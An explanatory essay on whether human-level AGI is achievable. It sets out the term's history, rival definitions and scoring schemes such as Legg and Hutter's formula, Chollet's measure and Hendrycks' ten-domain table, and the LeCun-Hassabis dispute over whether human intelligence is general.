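# Can AGI that matches humans in every domain be built, or is it a mirage?

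## What is in dispute when AGI is called a mirage?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches human capability across all or nearly all domains, such as mathematics, language, social judgement and manual work. Several companies have declared it their goal. Some philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists call that goal a mirage, which can mean that nobody has described AGI definitely enough to build it, that no computer could ever have such an ability, or only that today's systems are the wrong kind of machine. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

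### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper is about the arms race that automated manufacturing might set off. Gubrud defined AGI by the jobs it could take over. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do whatever in industry or war would otherwise need a human intelligence, from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that such systems need not copy the brain or be "conscious".

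Few people noticed. The term spread a few years later by another route, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so Goertzel asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not much like it, but he preferred it to "strong AI", the phrase that the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, partly because "strong AI" implies that every existing program is "weak". Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel later conceded that "general" is a problematic word because no real intelligence is totally general, a point that critics now raise as an objection.

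The book, which Goertzel dates to 2005 and TRT World's *What's AGI, the AI frontier that promises super-intelligence in machines?* dates to 2007, set a different standard from Gubrud's, which required only that a system be able to replace a worker. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system didn't know about when it was built.

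The term "AGI" was a contrast to narrow AI, meaning systems that do one thing. The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes "AGI" as an attempt by frustrated researchers to return the field to its original aim of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that split the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on games.

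Two other ideas, superintelligence and consciousness, have since become mixed up with AGI. Superintelligence is AI far above the human level. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports a useful distinction from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the earliest large language models were general but barely articulate. People who ask whether a machine is AGI sometimes want to know whether it is conscious, which Gubrud's definition does not settle. A system could in principle do every human job without being conscious, or be slightly conscious and useless at most jobs.

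The meaning of AGI has also changed to leave out physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell notes in Scientific American that common definitions then narrowed, first to cognitive tasks and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

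### What "computation over data" means

Most of the current argument concerns one technology, the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training begins with text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty:

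loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6. The penalty, using natural logarithms, is about 0.51. If the network had given "Paris" 0.9, the penalty would have been about 0.11. The program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the penalty, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and moves on to more text. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about France. Any that the network comes to encode are there because encoding them lowers the penalty. To produce an answer, the finished model computes the probabilities for the next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

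Learning to predict text is only the first stage of training. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, using examples of good answers and feedback from people or from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, finds that earlier improvements came mostly from larger models and more initial training, while recent ones have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during use. The extra power lets a model write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Many models also accept images and use other programs for tasks they do poorly on their own.

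As a result, AI systems' abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, describes systems that answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long task.

So "computation over data" means arithmetic that fits parameters to recorded examples and then uses them. The data can come from sources other than human writing. When a model attempts a task, receives a score and changes as a result, some of its data comes from its own attempts. A robot's camera and joint sensors also produce data. An objection to learning from text alone may therefore not apply to a system that learns by acting, and a critic who wants to rule out both needs a stronger argument.

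### Three claims under one word

Critics often make several complaints at once. *The AGI Mirage*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, treats the shifting definitions of AGI as a symptom of a research programme in which the terms change when results disappoint. It grants that larger models brought real surprises, including tool use and the ability to pick up a task from a few examples, but contends that these abilities do not carry over to genuinely novel tasks. Agreeing on a definition of AGI would not help settle this second complaint.

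The incoherent-goal claim is that "general intelligence" names nothing definite that could be built. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She thinks different problems call for different abilities, some of which work against each other. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender object more to how people use the term, calling it a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the finances of whoever offers them. Bender (2026) adds that the umbrella word "AI" makes separate, purpose-built systems for chess, translation and protein folding look like one thing that learns flexibly. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives a formal version of the claim, in which saying that a system has AGI is undefined until the speaker specifies a distribution of tasks, meaning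 which tasks count and how much weight each one carries.

These seem to be separate objections. A vague word can still have clear cases, and the formal objection no longer applies once someone specifies the tasks. Gopnik's objection would apply even if AGI were precisely defined, because it is about how minds work.

The in-principle claim is that no computer could ever have AGI, whatever the method. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the plainest form of this claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model.

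The present-methods claim is that today's methods will not reach AGI, though others might. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, gives a common reason for it in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Developers have counted on scaling, the principle that more data and computing power reliably yield smarter models. Marcus replies that scaling is an observed trend, not a law of nature, and that it has begun to fade. He said this in October 2025, so every model released since then is a further test of his claim.

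People hold these claims separately. Joscha Bach, one of the early advocates of AGI, doubts the method but still supports the goal. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet, and that it would be more compact than a human being and would learn better from less reading. Landgrebe and Smith hold the in-principle claim but not the incoherent-goal claim. They cannot hold both, because a proof that machines cannot have general intelligence requires general intelligence to be something definite. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) combines the incoherent-goal claim with high hopes for machines. It argues that human ability is not truly general, so copying it is far too limited an aim for AI.

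They are independent of one another, except that if no computer can have AGI, then LLMs, which run on computers, cannot have it either. If LLMs failed to reach AGI, we could conclude little about computers in general.

### The argument from understanding

Behind much of the talk of a mirage is an argument that can be put in three lines:

1. A system can match humans in every domain only if it understands what it is dealing with.
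2. Computation over data cannot produce understanding.
3. Therefore, computation over data cannot produce a system that matches humans in every domain.

The computer scientist Peter Denning accepts nearly all of the argument that AGI is a mirage. According to SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence*, he argues that people rely on tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words. It includes common sense, practical skill, feeling and the background of a shared culture. A violinist, for example, can play beautifully without being able to tell a pupil how. Computers work only on encoded information, and Denning doubts that tacit knowledge can be encoded. He concludes that an LLM manipulates words and cannot know what it is saying, because words stand for meanings but are not themselves meanings.

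The dispute depends on which of two senses of "understanding" is meant. Functional understanding is the ability to use information correctly in new situations, while semantic understanding is a grasp of what the symbols are about. A program that reads an unfamiliar patient's notes and picks the right treatment for a fever understands the word "fever" functionally. To understand it semantically, the program would have to grasp the condition the word refers to, including the hot skin and the shivering.

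In the functional sense, premise 1 is hard to deny, since matching people in every domain includes coping with new situations, and premise 2 can be tested by giving the systems unfamiliar problems. In the semantic sense, well-known philosophical arguments, such as John Searle's Chinese room, can support premise 2, but premise 1 needs an explanation of why good performance should require a grasp of meaning. An argument that uses the functional sense in premise 1 and the semantic sense in premise 2 is invalid.

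Functionalists deny that the two senses can be separated so cleanly. They hold that a state is mental because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that leads a creature to flinch, complain and avoid the cause next time, so a silicon system with a state that played that whole role would be in pain. Similarly, a rich enough ability to use a word, connected in the right way with perception, memory and action, is a grasp of its meaning. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, blames functionalism for a commentary in *Nature* that declared LLMs to be AGI, and he describes the view in terms of how a machine behaves. This description oversimplifies functionalism, which also concerns the states between input and output. A functionalist could therefore deny that a particular chatbot understands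 anything and still expect a different program to understand.

The camps differ roughly by which premise they reject. Functionalists reject premise 2, at least as a claim about all possible computation. Agüera y Arcas rejects it too, for a more specific reason. Musser reports his argument that predicting the next word well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. People who define AGI by results, including Gubrud and Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, reject premise 1 in its semantic sense. Morris and her colleagues grade systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it.

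Critics of present methods need only a narrower premise 2, limited to the way developers now train LLMs. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus sum up their version in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* by saying that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. Those who think that a mind needs a body accept premise 2 for systems that only process records, but disagree about whether it holds for robots. Landgrebe and Smith reach the conclusion from the limits of mathematical modelling, without using either premise. Anyone who holds the incoherent-goal claim will object to the words "every domain" before considering the rest of the argument.

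### The range of opinion

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Earlier in the year, Brockman had told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there". Agüera y Arcas thinks that AGI came years ago, with the first language models. Others try to measure how close models are to AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57% on a test of ten cognitive domains from a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark,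 though he still expects machines to surpass people one day. Denning thinks it unlikely that the systems now under development will reach human-level intelligence, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that no computer ever will. Gopnik's view falls outside this range, because she denies that people have general intelligence either.

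## How is AGI defined?

Two people can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. Some definitions are based on paid work, others on mental abilities or how fast a system learns. Definitions also differ in which people they compare the system with. Among those collected in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Gary Marcus's calls for "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", while another requires a system to outperform the smartest humans in every cognitive skill.

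### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. One could apply this definition without a theory of the mind by listing occupations, checking which of them a system does better than people, and adding up what those occupations are worth.

Whether a system can do most economically valuable work depends on how that work is measured. Counting hours may give a different total from counting wages. Physical work is included, since people pay for building, cleaning and nursing, but a system that does none of it could still meet the definition if other work makes up more than half of the total. The total also changes as machines improve. Offices once employed people to do arithmetic all day, but that work was no longer worth much after computers took it over. If a system automated half the economy,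 that half could lose much of its value in the same way, and critics could then say that the system still didn't do most of the work that remained valuable.

Unlike most definitions, the charter explicitly requires autonomy. A program that outperforms an accountant only when another accountant checks every step would not qualify.

One question on the forecasting site Metaculus explicitly requires an AGI to do physical work. According to *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), the system must be able to assemble a model car, do well on hard cognitive tests, and pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to tell it from a human.

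### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any agent whatever, human or not. They surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) recounts. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula:

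Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could calculate, at least as probabilities, and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
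- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

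An environment that a 10-bit program can specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider a preference for simple explanations part of intelligence. Anyone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

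Deep Blue, the chess computer, gets a very low score under this weighting. It earns nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess is a complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has earned the best reward after each observation, because that program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

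Nobody can compute the score, because it depends on K, which no program can compute. Suppose some program could work out K for any string of bits. A programmer could then use it in a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose K is more than a million bits. The second program, including the first, might be only a few thousand bits long, but by the definition of K, no program shorter than a million bits can print that string. So the program for computing K cannot exist. Trying every short program doesn't help, because some of them run forever and no general method can tell which. A researcher can find shorter and shorter programs for an environment without ever being sure of having found the shortest.

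Legg and Hutter do not think this invalidates the definition. Mathematicians also define a random sequence in a way that no finite set of tests can confirm, and then use the best tests they have. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a large sample of environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes an attempt to approximate the measure.

The choice of reference machine seems a worse problem. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a suitable choice of machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single chosen environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue ranks near the top. Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking can change with the machine. They would allow only simple machines, but concede that no one has found an elegant solution.

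Even if someone solved this, the formula would not set a threshold for AGI, because it ranks agents on one scale without marking the human level. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score especially high, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

### How fast a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that it is a mistake to measure intelligence without reference to humans. Any measure of intelligence must apply to a range of tasks, he writes, and the tasks relevant to people are the only range we can now assess in a meaningful way.

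Chollet also separates intelligence from skill. A developer can give a system almost any amount of skill at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, so he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the test differs from what it practised. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise the same unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

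The last of these factors, which he calls generalisation difficulty, has a formula of its own. In simplified notation:

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

Here T is the shortest program that gets a perfect score on the practice examples, and S is the shortest one that does well enough on the test. H(S) is the length of S in bits, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given T. If H(S) is 1,000 bits and H(S | T) is 600 bits, the difficulty is 600/1,000, or 0.6. If T already passes the test, the difficulty is zero.

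Chollet uses a small example to show that preparing for surprises takes extra information that looks useless during training. A program is given two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rule "positive numbers are true" is very short and fits both, but it mislabels the next point, −0.1 (true). A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one would have labelled it correctly.

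Legg and Hutter had argued against building efficiency into the definition. If a rat could solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to measuring efficiency by brain size or computing power, but Chollet measures it by experience. We might well call a rat more intelligent than a person if it learned in one lesson what took the person a hundred.

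H is the same as Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute this formula exactly either. In practice Chollet relies on ARC, a set of grid puzzles meant to need only the basic knowledge he thinks people are born with, such as the idea that objects persist and the ability to count small numbers. He treats generality as a matter of degree. He uses "general" AI to mean a system with generality comparable to a human's, and he considers general intelligence in any absolute sense an unsound goal.

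### Levels and faculties at Google DeepMind

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which grade a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Systems from around 2024 were only "Emerging", the grade below "Competent". *How Far Are We From AGI* identifies "Competent AGI" as the grade closest to what most people mean by AGI.

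Physical abilities make a system more general under this scheme, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that they are not a prerequisite. It also reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the scheme for having only two grades of breadth, "narrow" and "general", and would use five instead. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, from tool to independent agent, because they see it as a choice about how to use a system.

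Because the scheme requires competence at only "most" cognitive tasks, a system could be hopeless at a minority of them and still count as Competent AGI. The scheme doesn't specify which tasks those may be.

DeepMind's later framework is stricter. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or movement
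- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and inhibition
- problem solving
- social cognition

Testers would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Both would work under the same conditions, preferably on questions that have never been public. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the adults the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Legg is a co-author, although in 2007 he saw it as a virtue of universal intelligence that it was in no way centred on humans.

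So far this is a plan for testing. The paper profiles three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to quantify how far AI is from AGI. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It divides that versatility into ten domains drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of test results by looking at which abilities tend to go together in people. Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100.

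| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, what other people believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
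| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

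More than half of the 30-point gain came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Long-term memory did not improve. Both models scored zero on storage, where the tests include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or the main conflict in a film from last weekend. In retrieval, both earned 4 points for fluency and none for avoiding invented facts. One sample question on invented facts is about Napoleon's key strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

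Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds for missing long-term memory, such as keeping notes or searching old conversations. They think a model that takes in a huge amount of text at once is using working memory to make up for its lack of long-term storage, and that this fails when a task depends on days or weeks of experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they acknowledge that looking up a historical date shows an ability to search, not to remember. Whether notes and search count as memory is therefore partly a matter of definition, and the answer can change a model's score by up to 10 points.

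There are other reasons for some caution about the total. People grade the answers by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals. Their examples are all in English. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The table also stops at GPT-5, so 57% is not an estimate for GPT-6 Astra or any other 2026 model.

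Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities that the theory of human abilities includes and their list omits. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), by contrast, gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight in its formula for generality and divides the other half equally among four kinds of reasoning, so a perfect reasoner with no body would get 50%.

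Whether AGI requires autonomy is less clear. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

### What "across all domains" demands

Suppose that a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. There is more than one way to average its scores:

arithmetic mean = (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%

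geometric mean = (100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0%

Hendrycks and colleagues combine the ten domain scores using an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. With a geometric mean, a zero in any domain would make the total zero. They warn that a system with 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

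Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to replace the plain average. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s's are the scores in the n domains. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, weak domains count for more. The formula gives the geometric mean at p = 0 (strictly, in the limit) and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and the result approaches the lowest score as p approaches −∞. Fourati averages the results over p from −1 to 1 instead of picking one value. This gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58% (his 58% for GPT-5 is one point higher than the figure in the table above).

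These lower figures look more exact than they are. Fourati replaces every zero score with one millionth, because a single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero. This gives GPT-5 a mean of 16%, but it would be 0% with a true zero for memory storage, and a different replacement value would change it again. Fourati also notes that his figures are close to the two models' results on some hard reasoning tests, but a match for two models is weak support.

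The geometric mean can also be lenient. If the imaginary system's tenth score rises from 0% to 1%, its geometric mean rises from 0% to 63%, although it is still nearly useless in that domain. The lowest score is the only summary that fits a literal reading of "all domains". Fourati rejects it as a measure of progress because it does not change until the weakest domain improves. That objection is fair, but it does not apply to testing whether a system matches humans in every domain, because one failure refutes that claim whatever the average.

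This standard is hard for people to meet too. If the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so the true share must be higher, but most people would still fall short. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person with mastery in every area, which is more than having a college degree. This may be why many definitions say "nearly all" or "most". But some gaps matter much more than others. A colleague with no ear for music can do almost any job, while one who forgets each week's work by the next can do very few, so weighting all abilities equally understates the difference between these gaps.

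### One system, several verdicts

A system that works only in text could be an expert at any task that can be done in a written exchange, from tax law to poetry, and still be unable to cook a meal or remember anything from last week.

| Definition | Compared with | Physical work required? | Autonomy required? | Is the text expert AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Human workers | No, but it counts towards the total | Yes | Probably not |
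| Metaculus question | People, in conversation and on tests | Yes, building a model car | Not stated | No |
| *Universal Intelligence* | Nobody | No | Not separately | No verdict, only a score |
| *On the Measure of Intelligence* | Human learning | No | No | Depends on how it learned |
| "Levels of AGI" | Skilled adults | No | No | Probably yes |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with secondary education | Motor control is on the list | No | No |
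| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | No | Not stated | No, 62% at most |

The answer is "probably yes" because of the word "most". If most cognitive tasks can be done in writing, an expert at all written tasks would be well above the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. One could object that Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the tasks that matter, and a system that forgets everything within a week hardly learns. But it could still pick up a skill during a conversation, and "most" allows for a few failures.

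The system does not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter because it isn't autonomous enough. Much valuable work consists of reading and writing, but a system that has to be reminded every week what its project is needs a supervisor. If it could rely on its own notes instead, it might meet the definition.

The 62% is what remains after subtracting the points that a text-only system cannot earn. It loses 10 points each for long-term memory storage, vision and hearing, and 8 of the 10 for working memory, because only 2 of those points are for text. It loses no points for being unable to cook. If it could see and hear but still had no long-term memory, it could score 90%, the case that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about.

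For Chollet, the system's expertise alone doesn't show whether it is intelligent. If developers gave it practice at practically every kind of written task, its skill reflects how much practice they were able to give it. It would be extraordinarily intelligent if it became an expert after only a few examples of each.

Teaching the text expert to cook would not by itself change any "no" to a "yes." Burnell and colleagues note that touch and smell could be useful to a cooking system, but they do not yet include those senses in detail. The text expert's missing memory is a much bigger problem, and anyone would count it as a defect of the mind.

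### A definition in a contract

For several years, the definition of AGI also had commercial consequences because of a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main partner and a major shareholder. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products, as Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains. That gave OpenAI a reason to prefer a looser definition and Microsoft a stricter one.

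According to a 2024 TechCrunch report, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues, who cite the report, object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can make that much money too. A generally intelligent system could also fail the test, for instance if its owner gave it away.

The companies weakened the clause in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. Microsoft secured its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, whereas it would previously have lost its privileged access once AGI was officially declared. An independent panel would have to confirm any declaration by OpenAI.

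In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 however far the technology advances, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Exame adds that this payment doesn't depend on AGI either, that the panel is gone, and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI if it gets there. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), from late July, also reports the end of exclusive access. Microsoft's licence therefore no longer depended on AGI when Brockman said that September that he thought OpenAI was "there".

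## Is human intelligence general, and is AGI a coherent goal?

The standard for AGI is human ability, which people who use the term usually assume is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, disagrees. He objects to the word "general", but his new company is trying to build machines that approach human-level intelligence. Other critics object to making AGI the goal of AI research.

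### Are people specialists?

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. His main example was chess, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Playing well requires searching a tree of possible moves and replies, and human memory is too small to search much of it. He also mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun wrote with Judah Goldfeder and two other researchers, attributes the paradox to evolution. Our ancestors had to walk to survive but didn't have to play chess, so walking feels easy to us.

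In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun says we don't notice how specialised we are because we can only imagine problems that we can understand. We therefore don't consider the tasks we can't conceive of when we judge how general our intelligence is.

This may be true, but chess is a poor example. People understand what it means to find the best move and know that computers are better at it. The same goes for route planning and solving equations, which LeCun also mentions, and for bat echolocation. A real blind spot would be a problem that nobody can conceive of, so nobody can give an example of one.

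The chess example is also about how well people perform, when generality is the range of things they can do. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is bad at chess by the standard of ordinary software. But a creature that was second-rate at everything would still be a generalist. To show that people are specialists, one would have to find large areas in which they can't learn to do anything useful.

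### General or universal?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. He calls a system "general" if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

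Hassabis thinks that human brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Because human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, he finds it more remarkable that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 than that they play chess imperfectly.

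LeCun and his co-authors answer in their paper that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, it has finite memory, time and attention, and within those limits it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The answers to 100 yes-or-no questions can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. A rule that gives a yes-or-no verdict based on those answers has to give one for each combination. Most of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to store about 10³⁰ separate verdicts. No brain could store that many, so a person could learn only a tiny fraction of the possible rules.

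But no computer could do it either. If being general means being able to handle most of these rules, then nothing is general, and this is not a particular weakness of people. Hassabis's standard, on the other hand, seems too easy to meet. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would also be a Turing machine, but nobody would call it generally intelligent, because people have to write its programs, and being able to run any program doesn't make it able to learn any task.

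A more useful question is how many kinds of task a system can learn to do well with the time and data it has. The fact that people designed the 747 is good evidence on this question. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Aeronautical engineering doesn't seem to be one of those tasks. If it is, the range is so wide that "specialised" seems the wrong word for human intelligence.

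AGI usually means a machine that matches human capability across nearly all domains. Whether such a machine can be built doesn't depend on whether human capability deserves to be called general. So LeCun's argument may justify changing the name, but it gives no reason to think AGI is impossible.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against definitions that claim true generality. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that David Wolpert published in 1996. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, every learner correctly classifies 50% of the examples it hasn't seen.

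Three mushrooms are enough to see why. Each of them is either edible or poisonous, and a teacher tells the learner that A and B are edible. That leaves two possibilities for C:

| | A | B | C | Learner who guesses "edible" | Learner who guesses "poisonous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1 | edible | edible | edible | right | wrong |
| Possibility 2 | edible | edible | poisonous | wrong | right |
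| Average | | | | 50% | 50% |

The learner averages 50% however it guesses. One that expects C to be like A and B is right only in the first case, one that expects C to differ is right only in the second, and one that tosses a coin is right half the time on average. The same would be true whatever labels the teacher had given A and B.

The calculation assumes that the two possibilities are equally likely. Suppose mushrooms growing together usually belong to the same species, so that the first possibility is nine times as common as the second. Then the learner who guesses "edible" is right 90% of the time, and the one who guesses "poisonous" 10%. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the two possibilities are no longer equally likely.

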